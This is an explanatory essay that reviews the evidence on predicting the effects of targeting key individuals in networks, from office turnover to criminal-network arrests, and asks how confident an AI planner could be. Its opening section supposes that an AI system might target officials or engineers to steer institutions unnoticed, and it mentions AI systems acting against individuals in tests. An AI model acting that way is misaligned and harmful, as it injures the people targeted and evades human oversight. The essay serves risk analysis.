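# Predicting the effects of targeting key individuals: the evidence, and how confident an AI planner could be

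## What a planner would have to predict

A person-targeted intervention is an action aimed at one person in order to change what a wider group does. It may remove the person from the group, or discredit, pressure, persuade or recruit them. Governments have killed the leaders of armed groups in the hope that the groups would fall apart, companies hire away a rival's best engineer, and health campaigns ask a respected villager to be the first to take up a new practice. A planner is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions by forecasting their results. In a person-targeted intervention, the planner expects a change in one person to produce a much larger change in the group.

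A capable AI system pursuing a goal might target particular people to achieve it, such as an official who could block a project or an engineer whose colleagues follow her lead. AI systems have already acted against individuals in some tests. The danger depends partly on how well a system can predict what people will do. If a system had a learned social model (a model of how people and groups behave, trained on data) that could trace the consequences of one dismissal or one scandal, it could steer institutions with little effort, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. If such forecasts are mostly wrong, these plans will mostly fail, but they may still do great harm to the people they affect, and a system that overrates its own forecasts may try them anyway.

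### An office and its most useful colleague

In an office of thirty people, one person, Maria, answers everybody's questions. A network is a map of such a group, in which each person is a node and each relation between two people, such as asking for advice, is a tie. Centrality is a score for how important a node's position is. The simplest version counts ties, and Maria has the most. Another version counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others, and Maria also scores high on that if sales and accounting talk only through her. Suppose Maria leaves. Questions go unanswered, a colleague who relied on her leaves too, and two of his friends follow him. This is a cascade, a chain of effects in which one person's change leads others to change, and they in turn lead others to change.

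Offices sometimes behave like this. In *Informal Networks*, Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) described a bank with 80% turnover among its tellers. According to interviews, tellers left less because of the bank's formal organisation than because of their ties to a few people they trusted; when those people left, "others followed in droves". *Please do not go* (2024), a study of turnover among software engineers, cites a contagion model in which one person's job search or resignation spreads to coworkers. Krackhardt and Hanson also described a "bow tie" network, in which many people depend on one employee but not on each other. If that employee leaves, the connections between groups can collapse.

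So the planner's idea has some merit, but the bank's researchers were explaining departures that had already happened. A planner has to pick the person beforehand, and then several other things have to go right.

### Five links

Suppose a rival firm hires Maria away, expecting her old office to lose its largest client. For the plan to work as intended, five things have to hold:

1. Maria is the right person: the office depends on her in the way that matters for this client.
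2. The action has its direct effect: she accepts the offer, and the help she gave goes with her.
3. The group does not adapt in a way that cancels the loss. Adaptation is whatever the remaining people do in response, such as replacing her, forming new ties or becoming more cautious.
4. The effect spreads from the people who relied on her to the work the client sees.
5. The final outcome is the wanted one: the client moves to the rival, and does not simply demand better service and get it.

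Even insiders can easily misidentify the key people in a network. Krackhardt and Hanson found that managers could map the ties of the five or six people closest to them but were usually wrong about everyone else. In one of their cases, the head of a computer company put a respected technical expert in charge of a task force, and within two months the group was deadlocked. The expert was central to the advice network, but only one colleague trusted him. In another case, a bank manager saw that a loan officer had no ties on a map of who trusted whom, and concluded that the bank could do without him. The officer had a close relationship with the bank's largest client, which a map of the bank's own staff could not show. *Identifying sets of key players in a social network* argues that the best choice of people also depends on whether the purpose is to spread something through a network or to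 break the network up. Standard centrality scores are not optimal for either purpose.

The next two links need separate predictions, because losing a key member can change how a team communicates with little effect on its results. *How teams adapt to exogenous shocks* (Edgerton, Cranmer and Finomore, 2022) reports an experiment with 52 teams of eight students who already knew each other. Each team played ten rounds of a strategy game, with messages allowed only along ties based on whose judgment each player respected. In 33 of the teams, the experimenters removed the best-connected player after round five. These teams then sent about one message fewer per player per round than the other teams, and the remaining players who had been tied to the missing one became more central. The teams' chance of winning a round fell by an estimated two percentage points, an effect so small that the researchers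 reckoned they would need about 7,000 teams to detect it reliably. The game was simple, though, and when a team lost its player the simulated opponent lost the same number of troops, so the experiment doesn't show that central people are dispensable.

A planner would have to predict both whether a group can adapt to losing a key member and whether it will. Research on hockey suggests that these can differ. Stuart (2017), in *Structural Disruption, Relational Experimentation, and Performance in Professional Hockey Teams*, found that injuries to central players hurt team performance, even after accounting for the players' individual ability. Teams mostly kept to their existing patterns of play, although those that experimented more with new ones did better.

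Losing a colleague preceded a wave of departures among the bank tellers, but fewer departures in a study of German workers. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied small firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly. On average, the remaining workers became more likely to stay and their pay rose, apparently because replacements were hard to find and the firms now needed the people they had. However, a death, unlike a resignation, does not tell anyone that there are better jobs elsewhere.

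Even if the effect of removing someone spreads through an organisation, it may not be the effect the planner wanted. *Calling The Dead* (2023), a study of communication networks at the World Trade Center, distinguishes robustness (functioning under attack) from resilience (regaining function by reorganising). It also cites research suggesting that organisations in turbulent conditions may need to lose some of their executives to adapt, because the old routines no longer fit. A planner who removes such an executive to weaken the organisation could therefore strengthen it.

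The probability that the whole chain holds is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the probability that one link holds given that the earlier ones held, so the formula does not assume that the links are independent. If each p is 80%, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. The planner needs about 87% at each link to reach even odds.

People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), most subjects preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, even though the seven draws succeed 48% of the time and the single draw 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from the high probability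 of one step and adjust too little. They thought the error especially important in planning, where success usually requires a whole series of events.

The 80% is an illustration, and nobody has measured these links for plans in general. Dividing the same plan into more steps would not make it less likely to work, because if one link is split in two, each half must be more likely than the original link. The 33% is the chance that the plan works in the way described. The chance that the client leaves may be higher, because the client might follow Maria for a reason the rival had not foreseen, such as friendship, without any cascade in the office.

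### Direction, average size and path

Forecasts about Maria's departure can be more or less demanding. The least demanding forecast gives only the direction of the effect, for instance that service will get worse. A more demanding one gives the average size of the effect across many offices, for instance that offices which lose such a colleague lose an average of 5% of their revenue over the following year. The most demanding gives the path of events in one case, for instance that in this office Maria's deputy will resign in March, two accountants will follow, and the client will be gone by summer. We can use these three grades (direction, average size and path) to score the evidence in later sections. Success at one grade is weak evidence of success at a more demanding one, and the plans that sound most impressive usually require a forecast of the path.

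The gap between grades is familiar from economics. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) notes that the detailed ups and downs of stock markets are hard to predict, but that a central bank can to some extent foresee the consequences of changing interest rates. The German study has a good estimate of the average effect. In the year after a death, the remaining workers earned about 0.6% more, and over five years their combined gains came to about €4,241 per firm. But the gains went mainly to coworkers in the same occupation as the person who died, and when that person was a manager or a specialist, workers in other occupations lost pay. Someone who knew only the average would therefore predict gains for many workers who lost pay.

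Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, complain that social scientists usually test whether an estimated effect is statistically significant and has the sign their theory predicts, not how well the theory predicts outcomes. To consider how good prediction could ever get, they imagine two extremes. In "skill world", some property of a person or a message almost fully determines its success, so anyone who could measure that property could forecast success almost perfectly. In "luck world", success depends almost entirely on outside chance events, and even a perfect predictor could do no better than forecast the average for every case. If cascades are closer to luck world, better data will improve a planner's estimates of their average size but do little to help predict the path a cascade takes.

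Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers predict a cascade's final size much better after watching it begin than before it starts. A planner choosing whom to act on has to make the prediction without seeing any of the cascade.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of hiring Maria away is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had she stayed. If the client leaves six months after she does, the rival's plan might have worked, or the client might have left anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened had she stayed, so any estimate of it rests on a comparison with cases where the action did not occur.

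The comparison is hard to make fairly because planners do not choose their targets at random. This leads to confounding, where the reasons for choosing a target also affect the outcome. Perhaps the rival went after Maria because it had heard that the client was unhappy, in which case the client might have left anyway. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If an army strikes at the leaders of the fastest-growing armed groups, those groups may keep growing, and the army may conclude that the strikes achieved nothing, even though the groups would have grown faster without them.

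A related mistake is to credit a removal with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees did worse after praise for a very good landing and better after harsh criticism of a bad one, and concluded that criticism worked and praise did not. But an unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average whatever the instructor says. For the same reason, a planner who removes somebody when violence or opposition is at its peak can expect some improvement even if the removal does nothing.

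Jäger and colleagues studied unexpected deaths to avoid such problems, since people often resign or lose their jobs for reasons related to how the firm is doing. They compared roughly 34,000 small firms that had suffered a death with similar firms that had not, and left out workers who had a hospital stay or a long illness in the previous five years. Wages and employment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the deaths, which makes it more believable that they would have continued to do so without them. The study is a natural experiment because chance, rather than a planner, decided which firms lost someone.

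### Base rates and calibration

Often no fair comparison exists, and the planner has to fall back on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has followed in similar past cases. Open-source software provides unusually large counts, because many projects depend on one or two core developers and contributions are publicly recorded. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, examined 36,464 projects and found that 32,689 had lost all their core developers at least once. Only 27% of those attracted a new one, so a prediction that an ordinary project will not recover from such a loss is more likely than not to be right. But Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied only popular projects and found that 16% had lost their whole core team and 41% of these survived.

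The figure that applies to a given project depends on which past cases count as similar, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Neither figure isolates the effect of developers leaving. Some presumably left because the project was already finished or dying, and the studies had no matched group of projects whose developers stayed.

Base rates are also easy to forget once there is a good story about the individual. Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The subjects gave almost the same answers whether they had been told that the group was 70% engineers or 30%. Even when a sketch contained no relevant information, they put the probability at about 50%. A planner might likewise neglect base rates when given a detailed portrait of a leader, his rivalries and the loyalties of his deputies.

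How far to trust a planner's stated probabilities depends on their calibration, meaning how closely they match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were poorly calibrated. Outcomes to which one group of subjects had in effect assigned a 10% chance occurred 24% of the time. A planner also needs to distinguish between cases. Someone who gives every abandoned software project a 27% chance of surviving will be well calibrated over projects like those Nourry and colleagues counted, but will have no idea which ones survive. Checking calibration also takes many cases. One removal that goes to plan can't show whether a planner's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time or only half the time. That takes dozens of forecasts, written down before the event, with the failures included.

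## What network models forecast when a central person is removed

A planner with no past cases to count can use a model of the group. Most claims that a few central people hold a network together come from one kind of computer experiment. The researcher takes a map of the network, scores every node for centrality, deletes the highest-scoring node and its ties, measures what remains, and then repeats this with the next node. The researcher usually measures the size of the largest connected component, the largest set of nodes that can all reach one another by following ties. If it shrinks quickly, the researcher concludes that the network depends on its central nodes.

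The calculation is the same whether the nodes are people, web pages or proteins, so it is easy to apply a result about machines to people, for whom it may not hold.

### Random failure and targeted attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) ran the best-known node-removal experiment in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 ties. In one, nearly all nodes had about the same number of ties. In the other, a scale-free network, most nodes had only a few ties and a few hubs had very many. They deleted nodes either at random, to imitate accidental failures, or starting with those that had the most ties, to imitate an informed attack.

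In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5% of the nodes left the average distance between the rest unchanged, because random deletion rarely hits a hub. Deleting the best-connected 5% doubled that distance, and deleting the best-connected 18% or so broke the network into small pieces. In the more even network, how the nodes were chosen made little difference, and the network broke up after losing about 28% of them. When Albert and colleagues tested real data, a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing its best-connected 3%, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing its best-connected 6.7%.

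So knowing who is central helps an attacker a great deal when some nodes have far more ties than others, but hardly at all when ties are evenly spread. These thresholds also involve removing many nodes. Three per cent of that internet map is about 186 nodes, and 18% of Maria's office of thirty would be five or six people. The experiment does not support the idea that removing one node brings a network down, and none of its networks was a group of people.

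*Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (2026) points out that the "robust" and "fragile" results for scale-free networks use the same measurement and differ only in how nodes are chosen for removal. Calling a group fragile therefore means little without specifying the removal rule. The rule can be a list fixed at the start or, as *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) explains, a ranking that the attacker recalculates after every deletion. Recalculating is easy on a computer, where the whole remaining network is visible, but a planner acting on real people would need to map the network again after each removal.

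### Two groups and a broker

The person most important to keeping a network connected may have few ties. For example, a network of eleven people might have two groups of five, in which everybody knows everybody else in their own group, and a broker who knows two people in each group and is the only link between them. The broker has four ties, while each of the four people she knows has five. A planner who counted ties would remove one of those four, and the other ten people would still be connected. Removing the broker would cut the largest component from 11 people to 5.

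Now suppose someone in the first group has a cousin in the second, and the planner doesn't know it. When the broker is removed, the cousins still connect the other ten people, so the largest component falls only to 10. The planner knew 24 of the 25 ties, but the forecast was off by a factor of two.

Even the corrected figure is little help in predicting how the ten will manage, because the largest component is 10 whether the cousins speak every day or once a year, and whether or not they are willing to pass on messages for the others.

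### When effort depends on other people's effort

Economists have a different model, which forecasts how much people do and not just whether they are connected. In Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou's *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* (2006), each person chooses a level of effort, which could be hours of study or the number of crimes committed. Effort pays better when one's neighbours in the network also make an effort. In the simplest version, where people do not otherwise compete, each person's best choice is

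xᵢ = 1 + a × (total effort of i's neighbours)

Here xᵢ is person i's effort, in units such that somebody with no ties chooses 1, and a is the strength of the influence between neighbours. Everybody's effort depends on everybody else's, so the equations must be solved together. The solution is a centrality score that sociologists already used, Bonacich centrality (bᵢ). It counts all the paths through the network that start at person i, weighting a path of k steps by aᵏ. If a is too large, efforts raise one another without limit and the model has no solution.

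The key player is the person whose removal reduces the group's total effort the most. Removing someone takes away her own effort and also the extra effort that she prompted in others, directly or through intermediaries. Ballester and colleagues proved that, in these units, the two losses together come to

cᵢ = bᵢ² / mᵢᵢ

where mᵢᵢ is the weighted count of paths that start at person i and return to her. They tried the formula on the same network of two groups and a broker. The percentages below follow from their results.

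| Person removed | Ties | Largest component afterwards | Fall in total effort if a = 0.1 | Fall in total effort if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broker | 4 | 5 | 15% | 45% |
| A group member who knows the broker | 5 | 10 | 17% | 44% |
| Any other group member | 4 | 10 | 14% | 36% |

In the effort model, the key player is a group member who knows the broker when influence is weak, and the broker herself when it is strong. Removing either has nearly the same effect, so a planner who chose the wrong one would lose little. But a planner who misjudged the strength of influence, a, would badly misjudge the size of the effect, which is about three times as large at 0.2 as at 0.1. The two models also disagree about the broker. Removing her does far more damage than removing anyone else when damage is measured by the largest component, but her removal doesn't stand out in this way in the effort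 model.

The effect is even harder to forecast when several people are removed. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) notes that the effect of removing a set of nodes generally can't be calculated from the effects of removing each one alone. In the example with a = 0.2, the broker is the key player, but the pair whose removal reduces effort most does not include her.

The formula assumes that payoffs take one particular mathematical form, that people settle into a stable pattern in which each does the best they can given what the others do, and that the remaining ties stay the same after the removal. In *Who is the Key Player?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020) call the last of these the "invariant network assumption" and try dropping it. They used a survey of 173 students at one American school, which recorded friendships and minor delinquency such as smoking and skipping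 school. After estimating how friendships form, they simulated removing each student 1,000 times, letting the remaining students change their friends each time.

Removing the key player reduced simulated delinquency by 7.41%, compared with 1.30% for a random student and 1.48% for the most delinquent one. Letting friendships change had little effect on the ranking of students, with a correlation of 0.92 between the rankings with and without fixed ties. The method used to estimate friends' influence on each other had a much larger effect. A conventional method put this influence slightly below zero, while the one Lee and colleagues preferred put it at 0.086. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.38, and removing the key player chosen with the conventional estimate reduced delinquency by 4.36%.

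The 7.41% is what would happen if the model were right, since no student left the school in this study. The same model identified the key player and calculated the benefit of removing them. The study does show that a planner with a complete map of friendships could still choose the wrong person, because the map does not indicate how strongly friends influence each other.

### AI systems trained to choose nodes

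Network dismantling is the task of breaking up a network by removing as few nodes as possible. It is NP-hard, meaning no known method is sure to find the best answer for every large network in a reasonable time. Researchers have devised many shortcuts, and in recent years have trained AI systems to find their own. These systems are simple AI planners whose only action is to remove a node.

A well-known one is FINDER (2020). Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) describe how it works in *Garbage in Garbage out*. In training, the program deletes nodes one at a time from an artificial network of 30 to 50 nodes. The more a deletion reduces the network's connectivity, the larger the reward. The program picks nodes at random at first. Over many networks,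 it learns to estimate how much reward will follow from deleting each node, and it increasingly picks the node with the highest estimate. Users can then apply it to real networks it has never seen.

The score it tries to make as small as possible is

R = (1/N) × Σ (connectivity after k deletions / connectivity at the start)

where N is the number of nodes and the sum runs over all deletions, from k = 1 to N. If connectivity means the size of the largest component, a low R means that the network fell apart early. Nothing in the score depends on what the nodes do for one another or whether a removal serves any purpose. The training networks are also passive: their nodes do not form new ties, find replacements or hide. FINDER's skill is closer to skill at a puzzle with all the pieces in view than to an understanding of people.

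Later systems have much the same goal. The system in *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) also learns to shrink the largest component as early as possible. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) deals with networks that depend on each other, and its reward combines the connected part that remains with the cost of removing each node. Neither reward accounts for how the remaining nodes might react. Some developers have begun to deal with unreliable maps. A survey, *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025), lists AdaRisk, a system that looks for fragile nodes in networks whose structure is uncertain.

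Machine-learned methods do not yet have a clear advantage even at the puzzle of breaking up a fully mapped network. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods, 12 of them learned, on 185 networks with between 14 and 1.69 million nodes. One test measured how many nodes each method had to delete to shrink the largest connected component to a tenth of the network. Random deletion had to remove a median of 77% of the nodes, while deleting the nodes with the most ties required a median of only 20%. Targeting therefore works very well when the map is complete and correct. But the learned methods did not consistently beat the older ones, some of which typically took a second or two. The rankings also changed with the measure. Some methods that reached the target with few deletions left relatively many pairs of nodes connected along the way.

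### Missing people and wrong ties

Planners rarely have a complete map of a network. Yeung and colleagues tested how much this matters on four criminal networks that earlier researchers had reconstructed, mainly from court evidence: the Madrid train bombers (17 people), a New York cocaine ring (28), a London youth gang (54) and part of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia (139). Two people were linked if, for example, they had spoken on a tapped phone or been arrested together.

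They ranked the people in each network by nine methods, including FINDER, and for each ranking removed people one at a time. They then plotted the size of the largest component, as a share of the original network, against the share of people removed, and measured the area under the curve. An area near 0 means the network collapsed almost at once. If the remaining people always stay connected, the area is 0.5. With the full map, the average area across methods was 0.108 for the cocaine ring, where one person had a very large share of the ties, and 0.332 for the 'Ndrangheta network, where ties were more evenly spread.

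Yeung and colleagues then hid some of the people at random and repeated the removals using only the remaining map, with 1,000 simulations for each method at each level of completeness. In all four networks, the area grew almost linearly as more people were hidden. They concluded that 20% missing data "can severely impair" the leading methods. For the 'Ndrangheta network, their fitted line rises by about 0.07 for each tenth of the people missing, so leaving out a fifth of them would add about 0.14 to the average of 0.332. Some of this increase probably occurs simply because nobody can remove a person who isn't on the map, but a planner would have the same problem.

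Wrong ties did less harm than people missing from the map. In another set of simulations, Yeung and colleagues kept everybody on the map but added, deleted or moved some of the ties. One wrong tie per person made very little difference. With up to two per person, the area rose by about 0.06 in the cocaine ring and only 0.006 in the London gang, and more errors did not always make the result worse.

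The simulated errors did less damage than the missing tie in the example of the cousins because they fell at random, whereas I put that tie where it mattered most. The area also averages over a long series of removals. The London gang had 315 recorded ties among 54 people, so most people were connected in several ways and one tie more or less made little difference. The cocaine ring, with 40 ties among 28 people, was more sensitive. A planner with a slightly faulty map might therefore forecast fairly well on average over many removals and still be completely wrong about one.

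The study probably understates the problem in two ways. It treats the court records as complete, although investigators may have missed people. It also hides people at random, but real investigators are presumably most likely to miss the careful ones. A group can also arrange its ties to make its leader look unimportant. When Yeung and colleagues simulated this, the centralised networks also became harder to break up.

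Deciding what counts as a tie can matter as much as finding it. *Modeling Terrorist Networks* (Fellman and Wright, 2003) discusses a map of the September 11 hijackers that the network analyst Valdis Krebs drew from public information after the attacks, when investigators already knew who had taken part. Krebs still had to deal with missing people and ties, uncertainty about whom to include, and a network that kept changing. On his map, Mohamed Atta scored highest on three measures of centrality. When the weakest ties were left out, mostly recent contacts such as phone calls just before the attacks, another hijacker, Nawaf Alhazmi, scored highest on two of the three.

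### What the models take for granted

Behind most of these forecasts are four assumptions, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The data are complete. The simulations by Yeung and colleagues test this directly, and the forecasts get much worse when people are missing.
2. Ties stay fixed. The school study relaxed this and found little change in who mattered most, but only in a simulation of teenage friendships. Models in which the group adapts, checked against a wiretapped network, are a harder test.
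3. Nobody replaces the person removed. In the model, the position disappears along with its holder. Some of the open-source projects that Nourry and colleagues counted did find new core developers, though most did not. Records of armed groups and criminal organisations whose leaders were captured or killed show how often replacement happens when somebody removes a leader on purpose.
4. Connection is the same as function, so that a group whose largest component shrinks can do less. The experiment by Edgerton and colleagues is a warning here, since student teams that lost their best-connected player communicated less but won almost as often. Failed assassinations and sudden deaths allow fairer comparisons in places where more is at stake.

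The fourth assumption is the easiest to overlook, because the calculation can be run whatever the ties mean. In *Identifying the global terror hubs and vulnerable motifs using complex network dynamics*, Husain, Sharma and colleagues (2018) applied the removal model to a database of terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2016, linking each armed group to the targets it had attacked. The largest component vanished after they removed about 33% of the groups, starting with those that had the most targets, compared with about 87% when they removed groups at random. They suggested that such results could guide counterterrorism strategy. A tie in this network represents an attack, not cooperation, so two groups that have never heard of each other are connected if both have attacked the same kind of target. Breaking that connection would not make either group less able to attack again.

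## Models in which the group adapts, checked against a wiretapped network

In a model with adaptation, the remaining people respond to each removal before the program measures the group again. They follow a rule the researcher wrote, and may fill the empty role, form new ties, drop old ones or give up the activity. Because the rule usually includes some chance, the researcher runs the simulation many times and compares the results with runs in which nobody is removed.

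The rule is a forecast of human behaviour, and two rules that both sound reasonable can give very different results. In the example of two groups and a broker, removing the broker left a largest component of 5 people. If the rule lets anybody contact anybody, a single new tie between the groups raises that to 10. If people can form ties only with the friends of their remaining friends, it stays at 5, because everyone's friends of friends are already in their own group.

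Letting people respond to losses can even reverse a finding. *Calling The Dead* simulated losses in 17 groups of people who used handheld radios during the World Trade Center disaster. Fitzhugh and Butts had earlier analysed the recorded calls and found that these networks relied on a few hubs and were very vulnerable to losing them. *Calling The Dead* kept the first half of each group's real calls, silenced between 5% and 50% of its members, and simulated the next 600 calls with a statistical model of that group's calling habits. The others did not know who had gone silent. When the best-connected people were silenced, nearly three in ten calls went to somebody who could not answer. Yet across all runs with losses, the average survivor could get a message to 21.8% of the others, compared with 11.2% in runs without losses. About 80% of the survivors who had not yet made a call began to do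 so, twice the usual share. Some of the improvement may have come from the survivors making more calls each, because every run contained 600 calls no matter how many people had gone silent.

### What adaptive models forecast for criminal groups

Most of this work is about crime, because police records sometimes show who was in contact with whom over a long period. Criminologists describe a trade-off between efficiency and security. Short, direct lines of communication help a group's members work together but expose them to the police, while fewer and more indirect contacts are safer but slower. After an arrest, members might talk more, to reorganise and make up their losses, or less, for fear of being arrested next.

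The best-known simulation is *The relative ineffectiveness of criminal network disruption* by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), which concerns cannabis growing in the Netherlands. According to the summary in Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), they combined police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012 with arrest records from the same region, and worked out which roles the business needed and how those roles depended on one another. They then simulated five ways of choosing whom to remove. Two used people's positions in the network, two used their skills and roles, and one was random. Three rules determined how the network repaired itself.

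None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient than before. According to Public Safety Canada's summary, this was because the original network had been inefficient and had no need to improve until the removals forced it to reorganise. Duijn and colleagues still thought sustained police pressure could eventually succeed, because they expected the more efficient network to become more visible over time.

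Central people matter more in other models. Bright, Greenhill, Britz and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, simulated five kinds of removal both with and without adaptation. Removing the people with the highest betweenness (the centrality score based on shortest paths) disrupted the network in the fewest steps. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built a simulation from 16,847 drug sales among 7,295 users of an online market. Removing central users was effective on a large scale, but when the attack touched only a small part of the market, deleting many weakly connected users or flooding the market with false signals deterred more trade.

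Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how hard and how often the simulated police strike. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, used details from a 984-page court document about a Naples clan to model a cocaine organisation that starts with 44 members and runs for five years. They varied how far the organisation favoured efficiency over security. The efficient versions coped better with light arrests, while the secure ones were more likely to survive when arrests were heavier and came later. A planner using this model would need to know which kind of group it faced before it could forecast even whether the group would survive.

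### The Dutch police study

In 2020 police in France, Britain and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic, after gaining access to an encrypted messaging service. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, use the operation to illustrate how quickly criminal markets can recover. They cite large drug seizures in Rotterdam, including 4,178 kilograms of cocaine reported in October 2021, and a British drug market that soon returned to record levels. The example is suggestive, but seizures can rise because there are more drugs or because the police find more of them, and nobody knows how large the market would have been without the operation.

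Their own study uses intelligence from the Dutch National Police up to 2023. (The January 2025 preprint gives the starting year as both 2006 and 2009.) After they dropped people whose roles were unknown, 603 of 8,995 entries remained, which formed a network of 295 people. They used this network to set up a model in which simulated people (agents) weigh the benefits of crime against its risks.

Each agent is either active in crime or inactive, and has a role such as transport or management. A team is a set of agents that fills every role the business needs, drawn from an agent's contacts and their contacts. An inactive agent gets nothing. An active one gets

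payoff = b × (teams in which everyone is active) − c × (all possible teams)

where b is the benefit from a working team and c is the cost of being visible to the police. More contacts therefore bring more opportunities and more risk. The agents take turns to consider a change, which may be starting or stopping crime, or adding or dropping a tie. An agent makes the change with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gain/ε))

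where the gain is the increase in its payoff and ε measures how error-prone its decisions are. In the version fitted to the Dutch data, ε is 11. An agent that would gain 11 units from a change makes it 73% of the time, and one that would lose 11 units still makes it 27% of the time.

Van Elteren and colleagues let the network settle and then intervened between one and twenty times. In some runs they arrested agents, which cut them off from everyone else. In other runs they turned active agents inactive, to represent informants, or gave agents new ties, to represent social reintegration. They then measured the share of agents active in crime and the number of ties between them.

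Arresting the agents with the highest betweenness was among the most effective interventions tested, but the reduction in activity was temporary. Many networks also returned to their earlier state after other interventions, and arrests based on an agent's role raised activity in some runs and lowered it in others. Across the simulations, activity after an intervention varied by up to 50% from its baseline. In some cases activity rose while ties became fewer, which is termed "criminal opacity amplification" because the group becomes harder to see as it becomes more active. The final version of *The paradox of intervention*, published in December 2025, adds that giving a person more ties can also increase criminal activity or connectivity, which is a concern for reintegration programmes.

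It is hard to say how much of this would happen in a real network. The University of Amsterdam said in a statement that the model reproduced patterns in the police data and that acting on central people can work, but only under specific conditions. However, in the preprint, van Elteren and colleagues fitted the model to the ties on the police map and to an assumed level of activity (they counted everybody on the map as active). They did not fit it to records from before and after particular arrests. They also built part of the response into the model. Because they assumed that criminals become more cautious after police action, they let agents form ties with anyone before an intervention, but only with their contacts' contacts afterwards. The model shows that several quite different outcomes are possible when people adapt, but it is weaker evidence about which to expect.

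### An arrest in the middle of an investigation

Checking such a model against events requires maps of the same group before and after a central person disappears. These are rare because police usually stop collecting information after making arrests. One exception is Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation from November 2008 to July 2010 into a network that brought cocaine and hashish to Italy through Spain. A second anti-mafia office was also investigating one of the suspects and moved to arrest him in June 2009. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi 2021) attributes this to miscommunication between police forces. The office running Operation Cicala kept listening to the other suspects for another year.

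The arrested man, whom Berlusconi calls N3, had the most ties in the network and the highest betweenness. He dealt with suppliers in Spain, and his transport company's trucks carried a large share of the drugs. A planner using either centrality score would have chosen him.

Berlusconi divided the investigation into one period before the arrest and two after it. In the table, centralisation measures how concentrated ties are on a few people, and clustering measures how often two of a person's contacts are also in contact with each other.

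| | Before the arrest (217 days) | First period after (197 days) | Second period after (197 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Density (share of possible ties that exist) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average ties per person | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Most ties held by one person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Clustering | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
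| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Before the arrest, the network organised nine shipments of cocaine, each weighing between 5.2 and 14.6 kilograms, and one of 225 kilograms of hashish. Police seized five of the ten shipments, but the traffickers kept finding buyers to finance more. In the first period after the arrest, they completed only one import, of 6.8 kilograms of cocaine. They had lost N3's trucks and a group of Romanian suppliers, but they kept their other contacts in Spain and switched to smuggling by car. In 2010 they brought in 12 kilograms of cocaine in March and another load in May, and police seized 61 kilograms of hashish in June. The network ended only in July, when police arrested most of its members.

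Consignments per day fell by about nine-tenths after the arrest and then recovered to about a third of their earlier rate. The numbers are small, but a planner would have been right to forecast that losing N3 would hurt the business. A forecast that the network would fall apart would have been wrong for a year, and the network then fell apart only because of the mass arrests.

The removal of N3 could explain a little over half of the fall in communication, even if nobody adapted. Deleting him and his 26 ties from the first map, with no other change, would have reduced the average from 4.63 ties to 3.87, and the observed average was 3.24. The first period was also 20 days longer, which gave police more time to record ties.

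Berlusconi interprets the rest as a move towards security. One leading trafficker, for instance, stopped speaking directly to some of the buyers in Calabria and passed messages through an associate there. Berlusconi also estimated what made a tie between two people more likely in each period. High-status members had significantly more direct ties than others before the arrest but not just after it. The estimate fell only from 0.51 to 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.2 in both periods, so they may have stepped back or there may have been no change. The evidence is more convincing for members of the 'Ndrangheta, whose estimate was 0.25 both before and just after the arrest and −0.79 in the final period, when they evidently avoided direct contact.

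### Efficiency or caution

The simulation by Duijn and colleagues predicted that criminal networks would focus more on efficiency after police intervention, but the Cicala network became sparser and more cautious. Berlusconi suggests that earlier simulations may have made recruitment too easy. A program can fill an empty role with any available criminal who has the right skills, but real traffickers worry about whom they can trust. In all three periods, members of the Cicala network were more likely to work together if they were relatives or belonged to the same criminal organisation.

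The comparison is not a strict test, because Duijn and colleagues modelled Dutch cannabis growers and made no forecast about Italian cocaine smugglers. Their model may be right about the growers, but a planner who applied its result to the Cicala network would have got even the direction of the change wrong. A model that includes adaptation has to assume how people will respond, and that assumption can be wrong, just as the assumption that they won't respond can be.

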